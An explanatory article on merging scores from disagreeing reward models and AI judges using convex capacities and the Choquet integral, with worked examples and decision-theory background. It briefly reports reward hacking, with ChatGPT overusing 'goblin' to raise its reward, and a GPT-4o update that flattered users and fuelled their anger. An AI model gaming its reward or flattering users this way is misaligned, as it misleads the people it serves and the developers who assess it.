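# Combining disagreeing reward models and evaluators with convex capacities

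## Several judges, one score, and no agreed weights

Developers who train or screen a language model cannot have people read every response, so they rely on automated judges, which are programs that take a prompt and a response and return a score. Many systems use several judges, and the judges often disagree. Training needs a single number to increase, so developers must combine the scores. They usually take a weighted average, which requires deciding how far to trust each judge. A convex capacity is meant for cases where nobody can justify that decision. It gives weights to groups of judges as well as to single judges, and a formula called the Choquet integral uses those weights to combine the scores. The mathematics comes from decision theory, where economists use it to model people who choose without knowing the probabilities.

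### How developers build and use judges

The most familiar judge is the reward model, which is used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides this training procedure into three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow users' questions, then collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, and finally optimize the language model against the reward model's scores.

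A reward model is usually a language model altered to return a number. In the standard recipe, described in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026), developers use the model's output at the end of the response as the score and discard its outputs at all earlier points. The training data are pairs of responses to the same prompt, and human annotators or a carefully prompted language model label the better response in each pair. Comparisons are popular because people recognize acceptable behaviour far more easily than they can define it, according to the survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026).

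The Bradley–Terry model connects these labels to scores:

$$P(y \succ y') = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))}}$$

Here x is the prompt, y and y' are two responses, r is the score, and the left-hand side is the probability that an annotator prefers y to y'. Equal scores give a probability of 50 percent, a gap of one point gives 73 percent, and a gap of two points gives 88 percent. Training adjusts the reward model to make the labels in the data as probable as possible. Only the difference between two scores enters the formula, so the zero point of the scale is arbitrary. The score is also a single number, and Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* that a reward model of this kind provides no measure of its own uncertainty.

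In the last step developers train the policy, which is the usual name for the language model under training, to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[r(x,y)\right]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\right)$$

averaged over prompts. The first term is the average score of the responses that the policy π produces. The second is a penalty: the KL divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, normally the same model before this stage of training, and β sets the price of moving. The ideal solution multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by exp(r/β) and then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. With β at 0.1, a response that scores half a point more than another gains a factor of about 148 in relative odds. This is why Halpern and colleagues warn that errors which look minor in the reward model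 can become large ones in the policy.

Best-of-K uses the same scores without further training. The system draws K responses to a prompt, scores them and returns the highest-scoring one. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, express the strength of this selection, too, as a KL divergence, equal to log K − (K−1)/K. That is about 1.8 for 16 responses and 8.4 for 12,500, so the number of responses grows much faster than the divergence.

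Developers also use judges other than reward models. A language-model grader is a general-purpose language model that takes a response and marking instructions and writes a grade. A safety evaluator scores a response, or a model's behaviour on a set of test prompts, for harm. Developers often set a threshold for this score and stop a release that doesn't meet it.

All of these scores are meant to measure a target quality that developers can rarely observe directly. According to Coste and colleagues, when a policy trains against a fixed reward model, the score almost always goes up. People's actual satisfaction goes up with it for a while and then often begins to fall. Overoptimization, or reward hacking, means raising the judges' score while target quality stays the same or falls.

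OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a mostly harmless case in which ChatGPT learned to use words that raised its reward without improving its answers. Its use of the word "goblin" rose by 175 percent after the launch of GPT-5.1 and kept growing over later versions. Staff eventually traced the habit to a reward signal meant to encourage a playful "Nerdy" personality. When they compared responses to the same task with and without "goblin" or "gremlin", the signal scored the responses containing those words higher in 76.2 percent of the datasets they audited. The Nerdy setting accounted for 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 percent of its uses of "goblin". The habit also spread to responses without the setting, where the signal had never applied.

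Using several judges requires deciding how much weight to give each one. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes training with reward signals from many sources, whose relative weights shape the finished model's behaviour. An update to GPT-4o in April 2025 added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with other changes that had each looked beneficial when tested individually. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and fuelled their anger, and the company began withdrawing it within days. OpenAI tentatively concluded that the changes together had weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting this behaviour. A thumbs-down is useful evidence that something went wrong, but the scores alone do not determine how much it should count against the other signals.

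### Why judges disagree

Some disagreement is random noise. Human annotators typically agree only 60 to 75 percent of the time, according to earlier work that Coste and colleagues cite, so reward models trained on different batches of labels will differ somewhat. Models trained on identical data also differ if they start from different random settings. Averaging reduces this noise well if the judges' errors are independent, and if the judges are also equally noisy, there is little reason to weight them unequally.

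Judges can also disagree because the annotators who supplied the labels may want different things. Halpern and colleagues argue that fitting one reward model to such people amounts to holding a vote, whether or not the developers intended one. They report a theorem that Bradley–Terry training ranks responses by the Borda rule when the population's preferences are fully known and the model can assign any score to any response. The Borda rule ranks each response by the chance that a random annotator prefers it to a randomly drawn alternative. It favours responses that nearly everyone finds acceptable over responses that some annotators love and others reject. Whether this is a good way to settle the disagreement is a question of fairness between people, which more accurate judges would not answer.

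A panel can also disagree because some members are more reliable than others and nobody knows which. Suppose several judges are meant to measure the same thing, and at least one is badly wrong about the kind of response being scored. Running the faulty judge again gives the same wrong score. Averaging reduces the error but doesn't remove it, and as Coste and colleagues note, a policy can still exploit one judge that overestimates while the others are accurate. Enough labelled examples of the right kind would identify the faulty judge, but optimization tends to produce responses unlike those in the labelled data. Convex capacities are meant for this situation. Real disagreements probably mix unknown reliability with noise and conflicts of value, and a developer who mistakes one for another will choose the wrong remedy.

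### Ellsberg's bet

A developer who has no idea which of two judges to trust could give each a probability of one half and average their scores. The classic argument against putting a probability on unknown reliability in this way is a bet that the economist Daniel Ellsberg described in the early 1960s.

In 1921, Frank Knight distinguished risk, where numerical probabilities are available, from uncertainty, where they are not. Many theorists doubted that the distinction mattered to behaviour. Leonard Savage, a statistician, had shown that anyone whose choices satisfy certain plausible axioms acts as if they had assigned a probability to every event, even if they say they don't know the probabilities. In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, Ellsberg (1961) looked for choices that reasonable people would make and stand by, but that no assignment of probabilities could explain.

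Urn I holds 100 balls, red and black, in an unknown ratio. Urn II holds exactly 50 of each. A player wins 100 dollars for drawing a ball of a named colour and nothing otherwise. Most people are indifferent between betting on red and betting on black from a given urn, but most prefer to draw from Urn II whether the winning colour is red or black.

Let p be the player's probability of drawing red from Urn I. Choosing Urn II for red implies that p is below one half. Choosing Urn II for black implies that 1 − p is below one half, so p is above one half. No value of p satisfies both conditions, and Ellsberg concludes that an observer cannot infer meaningful probabilities from such choices, even approximately. Simple fear of the worst outcome doesn't explain the choices either. Every one of these bets can pay nothing, so a player who looked only at the worst payoff would be indifferent between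 the urns.

Ellsberg's evidence was informal. He asked colleagues hypothetical questions and gave them time to reconsider their answers in light of the axioms. Gerard Debreu and Paul Samuelson kept to the axioms. Others, including Savage himself when last asked, violated them and were content to keep doing so. A small minority preferred the unknown urn for both colours, which violates the axioms in the opposite direction. The bet shows that preferring known odds is a coherent policy that some people keep on reflection, and that a theory with a single probability for each event cannot represent it, but it does not prove that caution is the only reasonable attitude.

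Ellsberg used the word "ambiguity" for what sets Urn I apart. Ambiguity depends on how much information is behind an estimate, how reliable it is, and whether the sources agree. He observed that ambiguity can be high even when information is plentiful, if its reliability is in doubt or the evidence conflicts. A panel of judges can create this kind of ambiguity, since a developer may have millions of scores and still have no good grounds for saying which judge to believe.

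### Judges as states of the world

The bet and the panel both fit Savage's theory, which Barnett and Ding set out in *Expected Utility Maximization Under Weakened Assumptions Consistent with Behavioral Economics*, a survey of its successors. In Savage's theory, a decision-maker faces a set of states of the world, exactly one of which is true. An option, which Savage called an act, assigns a consequence to each state. For the two-colour urn, the states are "the ball is red" and "the ball is black". For a panel, the states can be "judge 1 is the reliable one", "judge 2 is the reliable one", and so on. If judge 1 is reliable, a response is worth whatever score judge 1 gives it. A score vector, the list of all the judges' scores for one response, is then an act because it gives the response's worth in each state.

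A user asks whether they can take ibuprofen with blood-pressure tablets. The system has three candidate answers. One recommends a dose, one advises against the drug altogether, and one makes general remarks and refers the user to a pharmacist. Three judges score each answer out of 10 on the same question, how good the advice is for this user. We assume for now that a 6 from one judge means the same as a 6 from another.

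| Answer | Reward model | Language-model grader | Safety evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dose | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| Avoid | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| General | 5 | 5 | 5 |

A cautious developer might choose the general answer, because it is worth 5 whichever judge is reliable, while either of the others could be worth only 3. No fixed weights that sum to one lead to this choice. The weighted averages of the dose answer and the avoid answer always add up to 12, so at least one of them is 6 or more and beats the general answer's 5. The developer is in the position of someone who prefers Urn II for both colours. If the weights were well founded, it would be right to object that the developer is giving up quality for a guarantee. Without such weights, the average of 6 rests on an assumption about the judges that nobody has checked.

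Gajdos and Vergnaud (2009), in *Decisions with conflicting and imprecise information*, studied a similar problem in which the sources are human experts. Suppose two experts both put the frequency of snowy winters at one half, or one says a quarter and the other three quarters. Simple averaging gives one half in both cases, which hides the conflict. Their alternative evaluates an option separately on each expert's information, then combines the two values using the least favourable weights from a permitted set. When the rule treats the two experts symmetrically, the result is the average of the two values minus a fixed fraction of the gap between them, and this fraction grows with the decision-maker's aversion to conflict. For example, if each expert's weight can range from a quarter to three quarters, an option worth 9 on one expert's information and 3 on the other's scores 4.5, below an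 option worth 5 on both. The experts supply probabilities, whereas a judge supplies the value of a response directly, but in both cases the decision-maker does not commit to a single weighting of the sources.

Hahami and colleagues instead treat the reward as a random quantity, and in the basic case each reward model in a group counts as one equally likely draw. They then score a response as if an adversary had shifted the probability distribution towards low rewards, with a penalty on the size of the shift to limit how pessimistic the score can be. This approach is convenient when the judges are interchangeable, for instance when they are copies of one model trained from different random starts. It is harder to justify for a panel made up of a reward model, a prompted grader and a safety evaluator, because equal probabilities would be a guess.

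Treating judges as states assumes that some judge is right. No state represents all the judges being wrong, so an answer that scores 9 with all three judges is worth 9 in every state, and no weighting, however cautious, will lower its score. Coste and colleagues give the same condition for taking the lowest score on the panel, which protects against overoptimization as long as at least one judge does not overestimate. One could add a state in which every judge fails, but someone would then have to decide what each response is worth in that state, and the scores can't be used to determine this. The GPT-4o update shows how a flaw that evaluations miss can matter. OpenAI reports that its offline evaluations generally looked good and that the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers had felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but none of the evaluations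 required for launch measured sycophancy.

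## How a capacity turns many scores into one

A developer who shares the caution of Ellsberg's players needs a rule that turns a score vector into one number without fixing a weight for each judge in advance. The mathematician Gustave Choquet supplied one in the 1950s. Barnett and Ding note that scientists first used it in statistical mechanics and potential theory, and decision theorists adopted it later. The rule combines a capacity, which holds the weights, with an integral, which applies them to the scores.

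### Weights for groups of judges

A capacity is a function v that gives every group of judges a weight from 0 to 1. The empty group has weight 0, the whole panel has weight 1, and adding a judge to a group never lowers its weight. Probabilities satisfy these conditions too, but capacities are more general because a group's weight doesn't have to equal the sum of its members' weights.

Barnett and Ding illustrate the use of this freedom with another of Ellsberg's urns, which holds 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, and would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No probabilities produce both preferences. Barnett and Ding's capacity gives red a weight of 1/3 and the pair black-or-yellow 2/3, but it gives black alone and yellow alone only 1/6 each. A 100-dollar bet on red is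 then worth about 33 dollars and a bet on black about 17, while "black or yellow" is worth about 67 and "red or yellow" 50. The separate weights of black and yellow add up to only 1/3 of the pair's 2/3. The remaining 1/3 is the pair's Möbius mass, which the player is sure belongs to black or yellow but has no grounds for dividing between them.

The same can be done with judges. Let judge 1 be the reward model from the ibuprofen example, judge 2 the language-model grader and judge 3 the safety evaluator. Suppose that judges 1 and 2 share a base model, meaning the pretrained language model that developers adapted to make each of them, and that judge 3 has a different one. The developer settles on these numbers, which are purely illustrative:

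| Group of judges | Möbius mass m | Weight v |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 1 and 2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0.2 | 1 |

A group's weight is its own mass plus the masses of all the smaller groups inside it. Judges 1 and 3 have masses of 0.1 and 0.2 separately and 0.2 as a pair, so their weight together is 0.5. Judges 1 and 2 have no mass as a pair. They may have inherited the same mistakes from their base model, so the developer doesn't treat their agreement as further evidence.

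One might want to give judges 1 and 2 together even less than the sum of their separate weights. If judge 2 were an exact copy of judge 1, the pair should get a weight of 0.1, the same as either judge alone, and its mass would be −0.1. A capacity can have negative masses, but a convex capacity can't have one on a pair, because convexity requires the weight of two judges together to be at least the sum of their separate weights. So a convex capacity can only deny near-copies a bonus for agreeing, and a developer who thinks that two judges duplicate each other has to lower their single weights instead.

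Treating judge 3 as a separate source is also an assumption. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) took the best judge from each of seven model families and found that the seven were equivalent to only 1.93 independent votes, because they erred on the same hard items.

### Adding up the increments

To compute the Choquet integral, sort the scores from lowest to highest and write them as x₍₁₎ ≤ x₍₂₎ ≤ … ≤ x₍ₙ₎, with x₍₀₎ = 0. Let A₍ᵢ₎ be the group of judges who give at least x₍ᵢ₎. Then

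$$C_v(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(x_{(i)}-x_{(i-1)}\right)v\!\left(A_{(i)}\right)$$

Each rise in the score counts in proportion to the weight of the judges who support it. Galand and Perny (2012), in *Search for Choquet-optimal paths under uncertainty*, interpret this for vectors whose entries are outcomes in different scenarios. In their reading, the outcome is certain to be at least the lowest value, and the capacity gives the plausibility that it rises from there to the next value.

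If a response has scores (9, 9, 2), all three judges give it at least 2, so the first 2 points count in full. Only judges 1 and 2 give it the next 7 points. Their joint weight is 0.2, so those points add 1.4. For (9, 2, 9), judges 1 and 3 give the extra 7 points, and their joint weight is 0.5, so those points add 3.5. For (6, 6, 6), all three judges give the same score, so all 6 points count in full.

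$$C_v(9,9,2)=2\times 1+7\times 0.2=3.4$$

$$C_v(9,2,9)=2\times 1+7\times 0.5=5.5$$

$$C_v(6,6,6)=6\times 1=6$$

The plain mean is 6.67 for both (9, 9, 2) and (9, 2, 9), so it ranks them equally and above (6, 6, 6). The integral ranks (6, 6, 6) first and separates the other two by 2.1 points, because its value depends on which judge dissents.

A weighted mean ranks (6, 6, 6) above (9, 9, 2) only if judge 3 has more than 3/7 of the weight, and above (9, 2, 9) only if judge 2 does. Unequal weights can meet both conditions, but they leave judge 1 with less than 1/7, and the developer has no reason to prefer judge 2 to judge 1. A weighted mean that treats judges 1 and 2 alike, as the capacity does, cannot put (6, 6, 6) first.

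On the ibuprofen question, the dose answer, with scores (9, 6, 3), gets 3 + 3 × 0.2 + 3 × 0.1 = 3.9, and the avoid answer, with (3, 6, 9), gets 3 + 3 × 0.5 + 3 × 0.2 = 5.1. The general answer, which the cautious developer in section one chose, gets 5, so the avoid answer narrowly wins. If 0.05 of mass moves from judge 3 alone to the whole panel, the avoid answer drops to 4.8 and the general answer wins. So a capacity does not always rank the answer with the most even scores first, and a close decision can depend on small differences in weights that nobody can estimate precisely.

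Rearranging the formula shows in what sense the integral is an average:

$$C_v(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}x_{(i)}\left[v\!\left(A_{(i)}\right)-v\!\left(A_{(i+1)}\right)\right]$$

Here the judges are listed in the order of their scores, with ties broken either way. A₍ᵢ₎ contains the judge in position i and everyone after it, and A₍ₙ₊₁₎ is the empty group. The brackets are ordinary weights that sum to one, but they depend on the order of the scores. Judge 3 has a weight of 0.8 when its score is the lowest, 0.4 when it is in the middle and 0.2 when it is the highest. Judge 1 has a weight of 0.5 when its score is the lowest and 0.1 when it is the highest. When its score is in the middle, its weight is 0.3 if judge 3's score is higher and 0.1 if judge 2's score is higher.

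Averaging over the six orders gives judge 3 a weight of about 0.47 and each of the others about 0.27. These averages are the Shapley values, a standard measure of how much each member contributes to a group. A fixed weighted mean with these weights would give 5.7 for (9, 9, 2) and 7.1 for (9, 2, 9). The extra trust in judge 3 therefore accounts for less than a third of the drop from 6.67 to 3.4 for (9, 9, 2), and the rest comes from weighting groups of judges.

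If every judge scores a response 1 for a pass or 0 for a fail, the integral is the weight of the group that passed it. *I2C-GRPO* (2026) uses this fact to describe a reward for training a model to sort alerts about attacks on computer networks. The reward is the total weight of the items that the model's report captures from a checklist of important insights. These weights are additive, but the paper suggests that a non-additive capacity could account for insights that repeat or reinforce one another. *Zero-Shot Event Causality Identification via Multi-source Evidence Fuzzy Aggregation* (2025) uses a non-additive capacity. It splits the question of whether one event caused another into six sub-tasks, prompts a language model on each, and combines the answers with a Choquet integral.

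### The same number from the masses

A developer may start from the weights and want the masses. Benabbou, Leroy and Lust (2023), in *RIGA*, give the conversion:

$$m(A)=\sum_{B\subseteq A}(-1)^{|A\setminus B|}\,v(B)$$

The mass of a pair is its joint weight minus the two single weights, so the mass of judges 1 and 3 is 0.5 − 0.1 − 0.2 = 0.2. The mass of the whole panel of three is its joint weight minus the weights of the three pairs, plus the three single weights: 1 − (0.2 + 0.5 + 0.5) + (0.1 + 0.1 + 0.2) = 0.2.

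The integral can then be written without sorting anything:

$$C_v(x)=\sum_{A}m(A)\,\min_{j\in A}x_j$$

Each group of judges contributes its mass times the lowest score that any of its members gives. This gives the same total as the sum of increments. As a threshold rises from zero, the increment formula counts, at each level, the weight of the set of judges who score at or above it. That weight is the sum of the masses of all groups made up only of those judges. A group's mass is therefore counted until the threshold passes the group's lowest score, so its total contribution is the mass times that score.

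| Group | Mass | Lowest score in (9, 9, 2) | Contribution | Lowest score in (9, 2, 9) | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 9 | 0.9 | 9 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 9 | 0.9 | 2 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 2 | 0.4 | 9 | 1.8 |
| 1 and 2 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.2 | 2 | 0.4 | 9 | 1.8 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.2 | 2 | 0.4 | 2 | 0.4 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0.2 | 2 | 0.4 | 2 | 0.4 |
| Total | 1 | | 3.4 | | 5.5 |

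The table shows where (9, 9, 2) loses points. Judges 1 and 2 are the only pair that agrees on a 9, and that pair has no mass.

A capacity on a panel of n judges needs a weight for each of the 2ⁿ groups except the empty group and the full panel, which means six weights for three judges and 1,022 for ten. Benabbou and colleagues describe a common way to reduce this number, which is to set the Möbius mass of every group above a certain size to zero. If only single judges and pairs can have mass, ten judges need 55 masses. The three-judge example doesn't fit that restriction, because the full panel has a mass of 0.2.

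### Why this formula and not another

Many formulas could reward agreement between unrelated judges. The case for the Choquet integral rests largely on a theorem in Schmeidler's *Integral representation without additivity* (1986). The theorem concerns comonotonic score vectors. Two vectors are comonotonic if no judge gives a higher score than another judge in one vector and a lower score in the other. For example, (9, 6, 3) and (8, 8, 1) are comonotonic, but (9, 6, 3) and (3, 6, 9) are not, because judge 1's score is above judge 3's in the first vector and below it in the second.

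Schmeidler proved that a continuous rule is a Choquet integral if and only if it is additive for comonotonic vectors, meaning that the value of the sum of two such vectors equals the sum of their values. The weights form a capacity if the rule is also monotone, so that raising a judge's score never lowers the result, and gives a value of 1 to a response that every judge scores at 1. On a finite panel, monotonicity can also replace the continuity requirement.

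The argument is short enough to follow on one vector. Any score vector splits into layers, for example

$$(9,6,3)=3\,(1,1,1)+3\,(1,1,0)+3\,(1,0,0)$$

The layers are comonotonic, so under an additive rule the value of their sum is the sum of their separate values. Additivity also means that three copies of a layer have three times the value of one. The same holds for other whole-number and fractional multiples, and monotonicity extends it to every positive multiple. The rule is therefore determined by the values it assigns to the 0–1 vectors, and those values are the capacity. For instance, the weight of judges 1 and 2 together is the value assigned to (1, 1, 0). With the weights in the example, the three layers have values 3, 0.6 and 0.3, which add up to the 3.9 found earlier.

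A weighted mean is additive for all pairs of vectors, comonotonic or not. Barnett and Ding explain that a weighted mean needs Savage's sure-thing principle to hold among all options, while the Choquet integral needs it only among comonotonic ones. Under this principle, if a judge gives two responses the same score, changing that score to another shared score should not change how the two responses rank.

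The example capacity violates this. The integral gives 2.7 to a response scoring (2, 9, 2) and 2.6 to one scoring (2, 2, 5), so the first is slightly ahead. If judge 1's score rises to 9 for both, the vectors become (9, 9, 2) and (9, 2, 5), with values of 3.4 and 3.9, and the order reverses. This happens because judge 1's score changes how much the other scores add. Judges 1 and 2 share a base model, so once judge 1 scores a response highly, a high score from judge 2 adds little evidence, while one from judge 3 adds more. Someone committed to weighted means will call the reversal inconsistent, since judge 1 never favoured either response. Whether it is a defect depends on whether judges can corroborate one another, and a rule that allows for corroboration has to permit some reversals of this kind.

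It does have a practical drawback. Galand and Perny studied route planning in which the cost of each road depends on an unknown scenario, and found that the usual shortcut of discarding the worse of two partial routes can discard the start of the best complete route. A similar problem arises if judges score a response step by step and each judge's step scores are added. A system that compares the partial responses (2, 9, 2) and (2, 2, 5) will keep the first, even though the second would be better if a next step added (7, 0, 0) to both.

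The same formula has support from outside the theory of uncertainty. *The Choquet integral for the aggregation of interval scales* (2008) considers a person who weighs several criteria that may interact, on scales where the zero point is arbitrary, as it is for reward-model scores. It shows that, given information about the person's preferences and some intuitive conditions, the Choquet integral is the only way to combine the criteria.

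### Rankings based only on the judges' assessments

Schmeidler's setting has states of the world, and treating judges as states means assuming that one judge is right. Amarante and Ghossoub (2021), in *Aggregation of opinions and risk measures*, work directly with experts instead. They call a ranking of alternatives an aggregation of experts' opinions if it depends only on the experts' assessments. The experts may have very different attitudes to uncertainty and need not be Bayesian, so they need not reason from a single probability distribution. Amarante and Ghossoub prove that a ranking satisfies one axiom and a mild regularity condition exactly when it is an average of the experts' opinions taken with a capacity. They call these rankings non-linear pools.

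This is closer to a panel of AI judges, since judges are sources of opinions, not possible states of nature. It also gives no particular reason to be pessimistic. Amarante and Ghossoub's special cases include ordinary weighted averages, quantiles such as the median, and pools of equally reliable experts. In their application to finance, the non-linear pools include Value-at-Risk, a quantile-based measure of losses that can rise when an investor diversifies. A developer who wants caution therefore needs another reason to choose a convex capacity.

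The definition is demanding for AI judges because, if the ranking depends only on scores, two responses with the same score vector must tie, whatever their content and whatever reasons the judges gave. *(Non-)Commutative Aggregation* (2024) studies a Pareto condition that seems weaker but has the same consequence. It requires the decision-maker to rate one option at least as high as another whenever every expert does. If two responses have identical scores, the condition applies in both directions, so they must tie.

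Language-model judges often produce more than a score. *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) argues that majority voting ignores the critiques that judges write, and proposes that another language model make the final decision using the judges' decisions and critiques. Liu, James and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeMoE*, keep each judge's probability distribution over possible scores, because reducing it to one number loses information about the judge's uncertainty. Their method chooses new weights for each example. On a benchmark of ten settings, it raised the mean rank correlation by 0.079 over a uniform pooling rule. Over sixteen settings, it beat the strongest single judge by 0.039 on average and did better in twelve. They also found that the best way to combine judges depends on the task and on which judges are in the pool.

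These results are evidence against using one capacity for everything. They are weaker evidence against using capacities at all, since a developer could keep separate ones for medical questions and computer code. Ignoring the critiques also has some advantage, because a language model that reads them and decides is another judge that a policy in training could learn to exploit. A Choquet integral is fixed arithmetic, and the text of a response can affect it only through the scores.

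Schmeidler's comonotonic additivity suits AI judges less well in some respects. It requires every extra point from a given group of judges to add the same amount, however large the gap between scores, as long as the order of the judges stays the same. Suppose judges 2 and 3 give a response 2 points, and each point above 2 from judge 1 adds 0.1 to the combined score, from the third point to the hundredth. On a 10-point scale this is harmless, since (10, 2, 2) gets only 2.8. But raw reward-model scores have no fixed upper limit, and a score of 43 from judge 1 would give the response 6.1, ranking it above (6, 6, 6). A sensible developer would take a score that far out of line as a sign that something had gone wrong with judge 1, and would give the later points less credit or none. The integral can't do this unless someone first caps or rescales the scores.

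Equal steps in score must also mean the same thing for different judges. Timonin (2018), in *Choquet integral in decision analysis*, calls the assumption of a common scale powerful but rarely justified in practice. Even a single judge's scores may not keep the same meaning. *JudgeProfile* (2026) notes that language-model judges may weigh the attributes of a response differently from one query to the next.

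Random noise causes another difficulty. Suppose a response deserves 6 from every judge, but each judge's score is off by one point, up or down with equal probability and independently of the others. The plain mean still averages 6. The Choquet integral with the example capacity averages 5.65, because it gives low scores more weight than high ones, whether they come from chance or a real objection. Responses with noisier scores will lose more than others of the same quality. Averaging several scores from the same judge before applying the capacity would reduce this loss if the noise differs from one run to the next.

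The result also depends on whether the developer averages over prompts before or after combining the judges' scores. Suppose a policy's responses to two prompts score (9, 2, 9) and (2, 9, 2). Combining each vector separately gives 5.5 and 2.7, an average of 4.1. Averaging each judge's scores first gives (5.5, 5.5, 5.5), which combines to 5.5. The two vectors are not comonotonic, so Schmeidler's condition doesn't require the two results to match. If a single judge is reliable on all prompts but nobody knows which, the policy is worth 5.5 on average whichever judge it is, so averaging first is correct. If different judges may be reliable on different prompts, averaging first hides the chance that both responses are bad. The usual training objective combines the scores of each response before averaging over prompts, so it treats the judges' reliability as a separate unknown for each response.

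## What convexity adds: pessimism and a taste for hedging

A Choquet integral is not always cautious. It returns the highest score on the panel if the capacity gives every non-empty group of judges a weight of 1. Convexity rules out such capacities by requiring that v(A or B) + v(A and B) be at least v(A) + v(B) for all groups A and B. Equivalently, a judge must add at least as much weight to a group as to any smaller group inside it. In the three-judge example, judge 1 adds 0.1 to the empty group but 0.5 to judges 2 and 3 together.

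### The lowest weighted mean in the core

The core of a capacity is the set of ordinary weightings that give every group at least the weight the capacity gives it. For the example capacity, the weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ must sum to one and satisfy

$$w_1\ge 0.1,\quad w_2\ge 0.1,\quad w_3\ge 0.2,$$
$$w_1+w_2\ge 0.2,\quad w_1+w_3\ge 0.5,\quad w_2+w_3\ge 0.5$$

Because the weights sum to one, a minimum on two judges' combined weight also sets a maximum on the third's. Judge 3 can have at most 0.8, and judges 1 and 2 at most 0.5 each.

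The main theorem about convex capacities says that the Choquet integral equals the lowest weighted mean over the core:

$$C_v(x)=\min_{w\in\mathrm{core}(v)}\ \sum_j w_j x_j$$

For (9, 9, 2), the weighted mean is 9 − 7w₃. It is lowest when judge 3 has the most weight the core allows, 0.8, which leaves 0.1 for each of the others. The minimum is therefore 0.9 + 0.9 + 1.6 = 3.4, the same as before.

The core in this example is a five-sided region, and the lowest weighted mean always occurs at one of its corners. The table gives the weighted mean at each corner for four score vectors.

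| Weights of judges 1, 2, 3 | (9, 9, 2) | (2, 2, 9) | (9, 2, 9) | (5.5, 5.5, 5.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 | 3.4 | 7.6 | 8.3 | 5.5 |
| 0.1, 0.5, 0.4 | 6.2 | 4.8 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| 0.3, 0.5, 0.2 | 7.6 | 3.4 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| 0.5, 0.1, 0.4 | 6.2 | 4.8 | 8.3 | 5.5 |
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 7.6 | 3.4 | 6.9 | 5.5 |
| Lowest | 3.4 | 3.4 | 5.5 | 5.5 |

The proof has two steps. The first shows that the integral is never above any weighted mean whose weights are in the core. Both are sums of the increments in the score, each multiplied by the weight of the judges who support it. A weighting in the core gives those judges at least as much weight as the capacity does, so the weighted mean is at least as large as the integral.

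The second step shows that some weighting in the core attains the integral. Suppose we add the judges in descending order of score and give each judge the weight that they add to the group so far. These are the order-dependent weights from the rearranged formula, so their weighted mean is the integral. They also belong to the core. If we build up any group B in the same order, each member joins a subset of the group they joined in the full sequence, so by convexity they add no more weight than they did there. The total for B under the original weights is therefore at least v(B). Without convexity this last step can fail, and the integral may then lie below every weighted mean in the core.

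In the example, each weighting in the core divides every group's Möbius mass among the group's members. The integral gives each group's mass to whichever member scored the response lowest. Its pessimism is limited, because judge 3's weight must stay between 0.2, its own mass, and 0.8, its own mass plus all the mass of the groups it belongs to. The integral is an ordinary weighted mean if the core contains a single weighting, and the lowest score on the panel if the core contains every possible weighting.

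### Sets of weightings that no capacity can express

A developer could skip the capacity, write down a set of acceptable weightings, and take the lowest mean over that set. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986) gave this rule its foundations in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*. They consider someone who has too little information to settle on one probability distribution, so they keep a set of distributions and judge each option by its lowest expected utility over the set. For a panel, each distribution is a weighting of the judges.

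Their theorem assumes that a person can rank all options consistently, without abrupt jumps, and never prefers an option that is worse in every state. It also assumes two further axioms. Under certainty-independence, mixing two options with the same constant outcome, in the same proportions, doesn't change how they rank. Under uncertainty aversion, a mixture of two equally good options is at least as good as either. A maxmin rule represents the person's preferences exactly when they satisfy all these conditions. The rule's closed, convex set of distributions is unique unless the person is indifferent between all options.

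Every Choquet integral with a convex capacity is a maxmin rule whose set of weightings is the capacity's core. The converse holds for two judges, as Timonin notes, but not for larger panels. A capacity can only set minimum weights for groups of judges, and a developer may know something that such minimums can't express. Suppose judges 1 and 2 are so alike that they should always have equal weights, between 0.1 and 0.4 each. The lowest mean for (9, 2, 5) is then 5.1. The capacity that gives each group its minimum weight under this restriction is convex, but its Choquet integral for the same response is only 4.2. The integral is lower because the core includes the weighting (0.1, 0.4, 0.5), which gives judge 2 four times the weight of judge 1.

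With four judges, the minimum weights may not form a convex capacity. *A Definition of Uncertainty Aversion* (Epstein, 1999) discusses an urn example, due to Zhang, that also works for a panel of judges. Suppose a developer knows only that judges 1 and 2 together deserve half the weight, and that judges 2 and 3 together do too. The minimum weight is then 1/2 for each of these pairs, 1/2 for judges 1, 2 and 3 together, and 0 for judge 2 alone. The minimum weights of the two pairs sum to 1, but those of their union and overlap sum to only 1/2, so convexity fails.

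As a result, the Choquet integral can lower a response's score for uncertainty that doesn't affect it. The responses (10, 10, 0, 0) and (0, 10, 10, 0) are each worth 5, and their even mixture, (5, 10, 5, 0), has a mean of 5 under every permitted weighting, but the Choquet integral gives the mixture 2.5. A developer with this kind of information should use the set of weightings directly, which requires solving a small linear program instead of sorting.

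### Why mixtures gain

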